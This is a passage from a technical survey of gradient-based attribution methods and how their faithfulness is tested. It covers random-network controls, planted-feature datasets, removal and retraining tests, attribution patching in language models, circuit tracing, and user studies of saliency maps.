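*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the random network as a statistical control. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analyses tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of noise give about 50 positive results.

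The paper reproduces the mistake with a BERT whose weights are all random, using its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in the activations correlated with sentiment at the 5% significance level, without correction for multiple comparisons. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted sentiment with some success. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depended on the words, so a classifier could infer sentiment from the activations.

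The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network and report how often they score as well as the trained one. If the trained network scores higher than each of 20 random copies, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Analysts can also randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained network, depending on which alternative explanation they want to rule out. None of this requires retraining a large model, and some of these controls take no more computation than one ordinary run of the network.

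This is a better use of random networks than comparing maps by eye, because it gives a number and an error rate. The analyst still has to choose a useful score, since a difference can be statistically significant even when the score is useless.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar. It argues more broadly that many questions about networks have no unique answer, because several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. If the derivative exists, it gives the only correct answer to how a given network responds to a tiny change in one input. But there may be several defensible answers to which features the network "used", and a gradient gives no basis for choosing between them.

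### Planted features

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the relevant pixels were. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square crossed by lines, which is unrelated to the label. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

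The networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the square changed almost none of the predictions, so one would expect a saliency map to highlight the digit and not the square. With standard training, the gradients highlighted both, in a simple fully connected network and in the image classifier ResNet18. With adversarial training, they highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suggest that standard networks have feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the relevant feature appears in other images. To test this, they made a version of the dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always at the top. On this version, the gradients of standard networks highlighted the digit but little of the square. The square was the same in both versions, so its lines alone cannot explain why the gradients highlighted it in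 the original dataset.

A smaller dataset from the same paper shows how leakage arises. Each example has ten inputs. One of the first five is +1 or −1, and its sign is the label. All the other inputs are zero. This network classifies every example correctly:

z = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

Suppose x₃ is 1 in a particular example. The gradient is 1 for each of the first five inputs and 0 for the rest, so it does not single out x₃. Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden neurons on this dataset and found the same pattern, with equal gradients at all five places where the signal could occur.

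They also prove a version of this result for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. If training converges, it converges to a classifier that separates the two classes by the widest possible margin. One such classifier has equally large gradients wherever the signal can occur and zero gradients everywhere else, even with a little noise in the inputs.

The derivatives in this example are correct. Raising x₁ slightly would raise the logit as much as raising x₃, even though x₁ had no part in the original prediction. So leakage misleads readers who want to know which input produced the prediction, but not those who want to know which inputs could change it. Gradient × input correctly identifies x₃ as the input that produced the prediction, giving it 1 and the others 0, but only because the other inputs are zero. In BlockMNIST, the lines of the square have nonzero pixels, so multiplying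 by the input may not remove them from the attribution.

A different network for the same small dataset has no leakage:

z = Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.5)], for i from 1 to 5

It also classifies every example correctly, but it ignores any input between −0.5 and 0.5. When x₃ is 1, the gradient is 1 for x₃ and 0 for everything else.

Adversarial training favours the second network. Suppose an attacker may change each input by up to 0.35, the limit that Shah and colleagues used on this dataset. Lowering all five inputs by this amount reduces the first network's logit from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which flips its decision. The second network's logit falls only from 0.5 to 0.15, because changes to the four empty inputs have no effect. In the paper, the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the input that carried the signal. Shah and colleagues do not establish how the same training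 suppresses leakage in more realistic images.

### Planted features and expert masks

Tests with planted features show clearly whether an attribution method works on the planted task, but Chaszczewicz warns that the results may not hold for real data. A real photograph has many features that help predict the label, and two accurate networks may use different ones.

Some researchers therefore compare maps with regions that experts have marked. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, did this for 11 networks on chest X-rays and photographs of pets. If a mask contained K pixels, they took the K highest-scoring pixels in the map and calculated what share of them fell inside the mask. A random map would on average score about the same as the share of the image that the mask covers, which makes the results easier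 to judge:

| Dataset | Share of image inside the mask | Score of plain saliency maps, lowest to highest network |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with signs of COVID-19 | 18.1% | 24.7% to 29.6% |
| Pets | 29.7% | 32.0% to 36.7% |
| X-rays with a collapsed lung | 1.4% | 1.4% to 3.3% |

The maps were therefore somewhat better than chance on the first two datasets, and between chance and about twice chance on the third. Larger networks did not score consistently better than smaller ones.

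An expert's mask shows where the disease is but, unlike a planted digit, doesn't show what the network used. Cedro and Chlebus point out that the networks may have relied on clues outside the marked regions. If a network recognised a collapsed lung from a tube that doctors had inserted, a faithful map would highlight the tube and score poorly against the mask.

### Removing features

Removal tests need neither a special dataset nor a mask. Muzellec and colleagues used one to compute their faithfulness scores. The insertion curve plots the output as an analyst adds features to a blank or blurred input in order of their scores. The deletion curve plots the output as the analyst removes features from the full input in the same order. A common summary score, where higher is better, is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, with each area computed as the average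 output over all the steps.

Removal changes the input by a large step, so the curves do not measure what a derivative measures. Take the model

f(x) = max(x₁, 1.5 · x₂ · x₃)

at (1, 1, 1), with zero standing for a removed feature. The prediction is 1.5, and the gradient is (0, 1.5, 1.5). The table compares a ranking that starts with x₁ with one that follows the gradient.

| Ranking | Output as features are added | Output as features are removed | Insertion area minus deletion area |
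|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 1, 1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | 1.17 − 0.50 = 0.67 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 0, 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1, 0 | 1.00 − 0.67 = 0.33 |

The ranking that starts with x₁ gets twice the score, although removing x₁ alone would not change the prediction. It scores higher because x₁ is enough to produce a high output without the other two. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term overdetermination for cases like this, where several mechanisms would each be sufficient.

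In the same example, the best single feature to keep is x₁, but the best pair is x₂ and x₃, so no single ranking can be best at both sizes. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) prove that if the best subsets are nested, meaning that each contains the smaller ones, the ranking with the largest insertion area gives the best subset of every size. They concede that this assumption is arguably unrealistic for many real models, though their method can run without it.

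Removal also creates inputs unlike any in the training data. For example, if two temperature readings are always identical in the data, setting one to zero can raise a prediction from 20 to 100, but that input never occurs. When an analyst blacks out part of a photograph and the score falls, the network may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be reacting to a black patch it never saw in training.

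The choice of replacement for removed pixels affects the result. Møller and colleagues scored three methods on one image classifier, ConvNeXt, replacing pixels with noise, black or blur. The methods included RISE, which runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the image, and their own method, Ra-NEM.

| Method | Noise | Black pixels | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |
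| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, which is reassuring, but the gaps between them vary. Ra-NEM leads RISE by 0.199 with black pixels and by only 0.063 with blur.

### Training an explainer on the curves

Ra-NEM differs from the other methods because Møller and colleagues trained it to do well on these curves. It is a second network that uses the classifier's internal activations to score each pixel. During training, they kept only the k highest-scoring pixels, for a random k, and replaced the rest with black, blur or noise. They then adjusted the second network, but not the classifier, so that the classifier would still give a high probability to the class it originally predicted.

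Ra-NEM was trained on 10,000 photographs and tested on 1,000 others. Its average score over four classifiers was 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for integrated gradients and 0.294 for plain saliency maps. On one classifier, VGG16, its score ranked only fifth. It was the fastest method.

Møller and colleagues argue that if the curves measure something desirable, it makes sense to optimise them directly, and that using three kinds of replacement should keep Ra-NEM from exploiting the quirks of one. But their success in optimising the curves makes them less useful for comparing methods. Ra-NEM was tested on new photographs but scored on the measure it was trained to optimise, so part of its lead over integrated gradients comes from that training. It could also score highly by learning which pixels the classifier recognises on a black background, even if other pixels produced the classifier's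 original prediction. In the example with three inputs, an explainer that maximised the score would put x₁ first.

Two other measures give Ra-NEM some support. Its maps for the original classifier and for one with random weights had a correlation of only 0.051, so they depend on the classifier. On ResNet50, changing the classifier's decision required blacking out 16.8% of the image in Ra-NEM's order, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for integrated gradients. But the second measure is another removal test, and black pixels were among the replacements used in training. Testing Ra-NEM on a planted feature, like the digit in BlockMNIST, would be a more independent check.

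Ra-NEM's scores also only rank pixels. A pixel with twice the score of another does not necessarily have twice the effect, so the method is not a substitute for marginal effects.

### Retraining after removal

Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, deals with unrealistic inputs by training a new network on them. Researchers first remove the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, so the black patches in the test images also appear in the training images. If the new network's accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining pixels did not. Shah and colleagues report that in the original 2019 ROAR experiments, several attribution methods, including the plain gradient, did no better than random rankings.

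Their own version, DiffROAR, compares the two ends of the ranking. They train one network on images that keep only the top k% of pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom k%:

DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative value means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for predicting the label than those with the largest.

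Shah and colleagues computed DiffROAR for four image datasets, averaging over five runs:

| Dataset and network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), fully connected | Positive | Positive and considerably higher |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST), fully connected | No better than a random ranking for most k | Positive |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), ResNet50 | Negative for k below 40% | Mostly positive |
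| Larger photographs (ImageNet-10), ResNet18 | Negative for k below 40% | Mostly positive |

On the house numbers with k at 10%, adversarially trained networks scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than standard ones. Allowing larger changes during adversarial training increased DiffROAR on all four datasets.

The negative values are surprising, but they describe the new networks and the information in the pixels, and don't directly show what the original network used. Suppose a model predicts the temperature from x₁ alone, and x₂ is an identical reading. The attribution (1, 0) is perfectly faithful. The top half of the features is x₁ and the bottom half is x₂. A new model can predict the temperature perfectly from either, so DiffROAR is zero, the same as for a random ranking.

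The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a method always keeps a pixel in the top left corner for cats and one in the bottom right corner for dogs. A new network could then predict the class from the position of the remaining pixel, whatever its colour. The method would score well because of information that was not in the pixels.

ROAR therefore avoids the problem of unrealistic inputs by changing the question to how much a network can learn from the remaining pixels. Shah and colleagues justify judging the original network by a retrained one on the grounds that similar architectures tend to learn similar classifiers, but they acknowledge that retraining alone cannot establish which features a network uses. This was one of their reasons for building BlockMNIST.

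### Genes in a tumour classifier

Grundy's *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing* (2026) uses both random networks and removal tests to study a cancer classifier. The classifier takes the expression (activity) of 60,660 genes in a tumour sample and predicts which of 33 types the tumour is. It is right for 93.1% of test samples. Biologists hope the genes with the highest attributions will reveal something about each cancer.

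Gradient × input initially seems to do well. It picks out known markers of the tissue where a tumour began, such as KLK3 for the prostate and ALB for the liver. Its top genes also matched 54 sets in a public database of genes that respond together to some experimental change, compared with an average of 14.9 sets for random genes with similar expression and none for the genes from plain saliency maps.

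Rankings from untrained networks also had significant matches that suited the type of tumour, and so did a ranking by average expression, which involves no network. Such matches therefore don't prove that the explanation had found real biology, although many researchers would take them as proof. Liver tumours express liver genes strongly, so any ranking that favours large inputs will place those genes near the top. The bird's outline appears in an image of gradient × input for the same reason.

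Grundy then replaced the ten highest-ranked genes for each tumour type and recorded the drop in the classifier's margin, which is the amount by which one class's logit exceeds the others.

| Ranking of genes | Fall in the margin, in logits |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 29.3 |
| Gradient × input | 28.6 |
| Attributions from an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average expression | 17.1 |
| Plain saliency | Less than 1 |
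| Random genes with similar expression | Less than 1 |

The evidence for gradient × input is good, but the controls show that it is weaker than the fall of 28.6 logits alone would suggest. A ranking from an untrained network achieves about 70% of that fall, so what the trained network learned accounts for the other 8.7 logits. Comparing the method only with random genes would have made it look far better than it is. Random genes may be such a weak control because few genes are expressed as strongly as the top-ranked genes, which makes close matches hard to find.

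The plain gradient passed the randomisation tests on images, but here it does no better than choosing genes at random. These results are compatible because replacing a gene is a large change, whose effect depends on the gene's value as well as its derivative. A ranking by derivatives alone can put a feature with a tiny value first, as in the investment example.

Even the rankings that did well in the removal test were unstable. Grundy measured the overlap between sets of marker genes as the number of genes in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.23 between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and 0.20 between different model configurations. Two lists of equal length with an overlap of 0.23 share about 37% of their genes. Each list may describe its own network well, but a biologist who retrained the classifier would probably choose mostly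 different genes to follow up in the laboratory.

Grundy adds that the matched gene sets mainly reflect the tissue rather than processes specific to cancer. A classifier can tell a prostate tumour from a liver tumour by recognising the organ. A faithful explanation of such a classifier would highlight prostate genes, which would not help much in understanding why the cells became cancerous.

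## Gradients compared with real interventions in language models

Replacing the top ten genes in a tumour classifier tests the ranking of the scores, but not the size of any single score. Researchers have also tested the sizes in language models by replacing one value inside the model, running the rest of it, and comparing the change in the output with the change predicted from the gradient.

### Words cannot change slightly

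A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens are discrete, so they cannot change by a small amount. But the model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and the numbers in that vector can vary continuously. Gradient methods for text therefore differentiate the output with respect to the embeddings, as *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

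This gives one derivative for every number in the embedding. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 768 embedding numbers per token. To get one score per word, some analysts take the length of the gradient vector. Others use gradient × input and add up the products for each word. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between two words' embeddings estimates the effect of replacing one word with the other. The table shows these calculations for an invented film-review model with two numbers per word.

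| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Length of gradient | Gradient × input | Estimated effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 3.16 | 0 | 5, for "fine" at (1, 2) |
| film | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.1, for "movie" at (2.1, 1) |

The length of the gradient ranks "dull" first, and gradient × input ranks "film" first. Gradient × input compares each word with a vector of zeros, which doesn't represent any word, while the length doesn't depend on which word would replace the original. Only the last column gives a prediction that can be tested by editing the review. That prediction depends on the new word (swapping "dull" for "slow" at (2, 0) gives −2), and it may be wrong because the slope at the old word may not hold all the way to the new one. Integrated gradients use the slopes along the whole path between the two embeddings, but the points between them are not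 words, so they never appeared in the model's training.

### Estimating the effect of a replacement

The same comparison works for values deeper inside the model. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". If Mary gives the bag instead, the answer is "John". The output of interest is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

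In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one of two sentences, replaces a single internal value with its value from the other sentence, and records how much the logit difference changes. This is a forward marginal effect for a part of the model instead of an input, and it needs a separate run for every part. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron values for a single text of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

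Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If a is an activation on the original text, a′ its value on the other text, and L the output of interest, then

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

This is gradient × input with the other sentence as the baseline. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the method to find the neurons behind various tasks. In its example of grammatical number, a neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between "keys" and "key" and the model's prediction is sensitive to that difference.

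The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that it is about 30,000 times faster than real patching when applied to every attention head at every position in a 100-token text in GPT-2 XL.

### Early comparisons

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads add information copied from other tokens, usually earlier ones. MLP blocks, which are small networks with hidden neurons, process each token separately. Normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size.

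In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that the gradient estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers, but bad for the residual stream and the first MLP block. Replacing the whole residual stream is a large change, and normalisation makes the model's response strongly non-linear. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). Lengthening the vector does not change this result, so the derivative in that direction is zero. The estimated effect of replacing (3, 4) with (−3, −4), which lies on the same line through the origin, is therefore also zero, but the normalised vector actually changes to (−0.6, −0.8).

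*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared gradient estimates with the real effects of intervening on individual connections in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were on average about twice the real effects. For the connection with the largest estimate, the output changed quickly at first and then more slowly as the intervention grew stronger, so the initial slope overestimated the total change.

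Even so, the estimates were useful. Earlier researchers had worked out by hand which parts of a model perform certain tasks, and Syed and colleagues tried to recover these circuits automatically. On two of three tasks, ranking connections by the gradient did better than ACDC, a much slower method based on real patching. A ranking only has to put the important connections near the top, so it can succeed even when the estimated sizes are wrong.

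The output must have a useful gradient. Syed and colleagues avoided KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones. Before any replacement, KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero, however large the real effects of a replacement are.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

An attention head computes a score for each token it can attend to, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are two tokens and the first has a weight of 0.99. The derivative of this weight with respect to the token's score is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. If a replacement lowers the score by 10, the gradient gives an estimated drop in the weight of 0.099. The weight actually drops by nearly 0.986, to about 0.004, so the gradient underestimates the effect by about 90%.

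The gradient can also overestimate the change. At a weight of 0.5, the derivative is 0.25, so the gradient predicts a fall of 2.5, but the weight can fall by at most 0.5.

Kramár and colleagues found that in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, saturation caused many false negatives, meaning important parts of the model with small estimates. The worst errors were concentrated among queries and keys. Each attention score comes from multiplying a query vector from one token by a key vector from another. The researchers' fix recomputes the softmax exactly for each replaced query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, the calculation then starts from the true fall of 0.986. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward runs.

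False negatives also occur when a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01 instead of 0.10. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass, removing the signal through one layer each time, and average the absolute estimates. This needs a backward pass for every layer, and it helps less when the analyst averages over many texts, because the cancellation usually depends on the text.

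They use the estimates to decide which parts to patch first. Real patching then exposes false positives with little computation, but an important part ranked low might never be tested. To limit this risk, they patch random groups of the remaining parts and calculate how large a missed effect could be. Across models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching did better than the other fast methods they tried, and the repairs generally improved it.

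### Results from 2026

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared gradient estimates with real patching in 14 combinations of model and task, using models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their error measure is the mean absolute error for the five components with the largest real effects, divided by the range of the real effects. The last column shows this error after a correction described below.

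| Task | Change to the text | Error of the gradient | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person who receives an object (5 models) | Swapped names | 14.8% to 22.3% | 2.9% to 18.0% |
| Completing a range of years with a later year (4 models) | Random token | 7.4% to 44.1% | 6.5% to 23.3% (3 models) |
| Recalling a fact (5 models) | Random token | 41.6% to 68.7% | 32.1% to 64.4% |

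The error depended more on the task than on the size of the model. Llama-3.1-8B had an error of 19.5% on years and 53.2% on facts, while the much smaller GPT-2 had an error of 44.1% on years.

The gradients ranked components more reliably than they estimated the sizes of their effects, though the rankings were far from perfect. Rank correlations (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, so about 68% to 86% of pairs were in the right order. In GPT-2, the gradient underestimated one attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th instead of 7th, so an analyst who kept only the top 20 heads by gradient would have missed it.

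The correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. In the attention example, this raises the predicted fall from 0.099 to 0.584. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each gives a predicted fall of 0.999, close to the true 0.986. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error on the names task from 19.8% to 3.5%.

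The correction reduced the error much less for facts, which is puzzling. Integrated gradients are complete, so with enough steps they must give a component's exact effect, but ten steps left an error of 64% for facts in Pythia-410M. Either the output changes very abruptly along the path, or the estimates and the interventions differ in some other way.

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network downstream of the replaced component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore consider repairs to a single non-linearity incomplete. They left the softmax repair, which applies to queries and keys, out of their comparison because it works on different units, so this does not refute it.

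Other recent work supports checking the gradient on each model and task:

- *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that a few components carry most of the error, and that each component's error is consistent across texts of the same task. A few real interventions can therefore correct later estimates.
- *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested models that control robots from images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, estimates and real effects had a rank correlation of 0.97. In π0.5, one type of change had a negative real effect, but the gradient predicted the largest positive effect of any type.
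- Arora and colleagues compared rankings of components in four language models. The weaker gradient methods disagreed with real interventions about MLP blocks, but not about attention heads.

A real intervention can also be misleading about a component's role. Nanda describes backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which take over when another head stops supplying the right name. Replacing that other head's output may then barely change the answer, even though it normally supplies the name. The gradient may give the head a large score, which overestimates the intervention's effect but is useful for finding the heads involved.

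### Treating parts of the model as constants

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the change in activation but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This is a family of rules for passing scores backward, designed to keep their total the same from layer to layer. For transformers, several rules amount to treating part of an operation as a constant in the backward pass:

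| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Hold the divisor constant |
| GELU activation, x · Φ(x) | Hold the factor Φ(x) constant |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Product of two values | Give each value half the credit |

The rule for GELU shows why this can help. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = −0.75, GELU is at the bottom of a shallow dip, so its slope is almost zero. Moving x to 1 raises the output by 1.01, but the gradient predicts an increase of only about 0.001. If Φ(x) is held constant at 0.227, the predicted increase is 0.40, which is still too low but no longer makes the neuron look irrelevant. The rule for products stops gradient × input from counting an interaction twice, as it did for price times quantity.

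Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of sentences with swapped names. Each cell in the next table gives two correlations with real patching, the first for the plain gradient and the second for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
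| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

For attention outputs, the plain gradient reached at least 0.88 in six of the eight models tested, so it needed little correction. The gains on MLP outputs were much larger. They came from the other rules, because these runs left out the rule that freezes attention.

The results cover one task, and correlation ignores scale, so estimates that were always half the real effect would still have a correlation of 1. The plain gradient still predicts the effects of very small changes better. RelP's advantage over integrated gradients is speed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that RelP needs a single backward pass, whereas integrated gradients averages over many points.

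### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic hold attention weights and normalisation divisors constant to make a model easier to describe. They also replace the MLP blocks with a trained substitute made of features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They add correction terms so that the substitute's output matches the original model's on the text under study. They apply the method to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

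With these parts fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. In the resulting attribution graph, each arrow's strength is the first feature's activation times a derivative. The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its value before its activation function. As in linear regression, these numbers completely describe the substitute model with its frozen parts, but not the original language model.

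Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graphs by intervening on the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. When they perturbed both models in the same way, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over further layers. The changes differed most in size, which the researchers suspect is due to the fixed normalisation. In the earlier example, doubling (3, 4) leaves the normalised vector unchanged, but doubles it if the divisor is fixed at 5.

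Fixing the attention weights removes every effect that works by changing them. In the example with two tokens, the predicted fall in the weight becomes zero, even further from the true fall of 0.986 than the gradient's prediction of 0.099. A graph can therefore show what information a head copied from a token, but not why the head attended to that token.

For some texts, the omitted part is the main step. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model found that word by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues report that this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

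Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for making such graphs from openly available models, so other researchers face the same limitation. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the option labelled B but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Further investigation found three features that were active on correct answers, and interventions showed that they played a crucial part.

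## Studies of people who use gradient explanations

Researchers test whether explanations are readable by giving people a task that should be easier for someone who understands the model, such as predicting its output, and comparing those who see explanations with those who don't. Many of these studies use Grad-CAM, which differentiates the output with respect to the last convolutional layer's activations instead of the pixels, so their results may not carry over to plain input gradients.

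### Predicting the model's output

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared six attribution methods in experiments with 1,150 people recruited online, in groups of about 30. Each participant studied 15 images in three rounds of five, along with the model's prediction for each image and, in most groups, an explanation. After each round, participants predicted the model's output for seven new images, without explanations.

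Each of the three tasks used a different image classifier. The first told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts could not tell apart by shape. The third often confused two species of fox. The husky and fox classifiers were wrong on half the images shown, so participants could not predict the output just by recognising the animal.

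The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three tests. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over no explanation.

| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map that ignores the model | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain saliency map | 65.6 | 84.8* | 60.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
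| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4* | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0* | 85.0* | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5* | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| Occlusion (no gradients) | 74.9* | 82.6 | 55.4 |

Input gradients helped people in two of the three tasks. Maps made without using the model, which highlighted eye-catching parts of the image, did not help, so the improvement did not come just from paying closer attention.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran similar tests with 32 students, using film reviews and a table of personal data for predicting income. They tested five methods, none of them based on gradients. LIME, which fits a small linear model to a network's outputs on altered copies of an input, came closest to measuring a marginal effect. It raised the students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%, but by only 1 point on the reviews. This may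 be because the same columns describe every person, while each review has different words.

Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons and found two significant improvements at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one, so the two improvements are weaker evidence than they appear to be. The students' ratings of the explanations also did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

### Why a sensible map can mislead

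Colin and colleagues investigated why the maps failed with the foxes. Scores from removal tests did not predict which explanations helped people. The visual difference between the regions highlighted in the two classes was a better predictor. People can guess the rule if a map highlights snow in one class and grass in the other, but if it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, they still need to know what about the ears matters. This account is plausible, but with only three tasks, other differences between the tasks could explain the results.

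A saliency map can leave out whether increasing a pixel's value raises or lowers the output, even when every derivative is correct. Suppose one model computes x₁ + x₂ from two neighbouring pixels, which measures brightness, and another computes x₁ − x₂, which measures contrast. Their gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), but saliency maps usually show absolute values, so the two maps would be identical. Brightening both pixels by 1 raises the first model's output by 2 and leaves the second's unchanged.

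Someone who sees a highlighted ear has to guess which feature of the ear the model used, and will probably think of one that a person would use, such as its shape. The map then seems to confirm that the model uses the shape, although it would look the same if the model used the colour of the fur. An explanation can therefore be plausible, meaning that it matches what people expect, without showing what the model does.

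### Judging whether a prediction is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a classifier had labelled a photograph correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most groups also saw an explanation. After a pilot study, the researchers dropped plain gradients and integrated gradients because their maps were too noisy to be useful. The classifier had mislabelled two thirds of the images, including some that the researchers had altered to fool it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

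| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation (no gradients) | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the main object, ignoring the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference. In a smaller test with 11 machine-learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68% of the time, and the six who used similar photographs were right 77% of the time.

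Heat maps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On everyday photographs, the classifier alone was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only its label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw heat maps were right up to 88.8% of the time. But even with maps made without using the classifier, people were about 6 percentage points or more above the classifier alone. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the maps drawing attention to the main object.

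In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four explanation methods, of which only Grad-CAM used gradients, on 950 people. In one task, 50 people saw a bird, a prediction and a Grad-CAM map, and judged whether the prediction was right. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but they had no group without explanations, so people might have believed the predictions just as often without the maps.

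In another task, participants saw four Grad-CAM maps for the same bird, one for each of four possible species, with the names hidden. They had to choose the map for the correct species. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but when it was wrong and people would need to overrule it, they succeeded only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

### Detecting a shortcut

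A network can be accurate because it relies on a spurious feature, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model.

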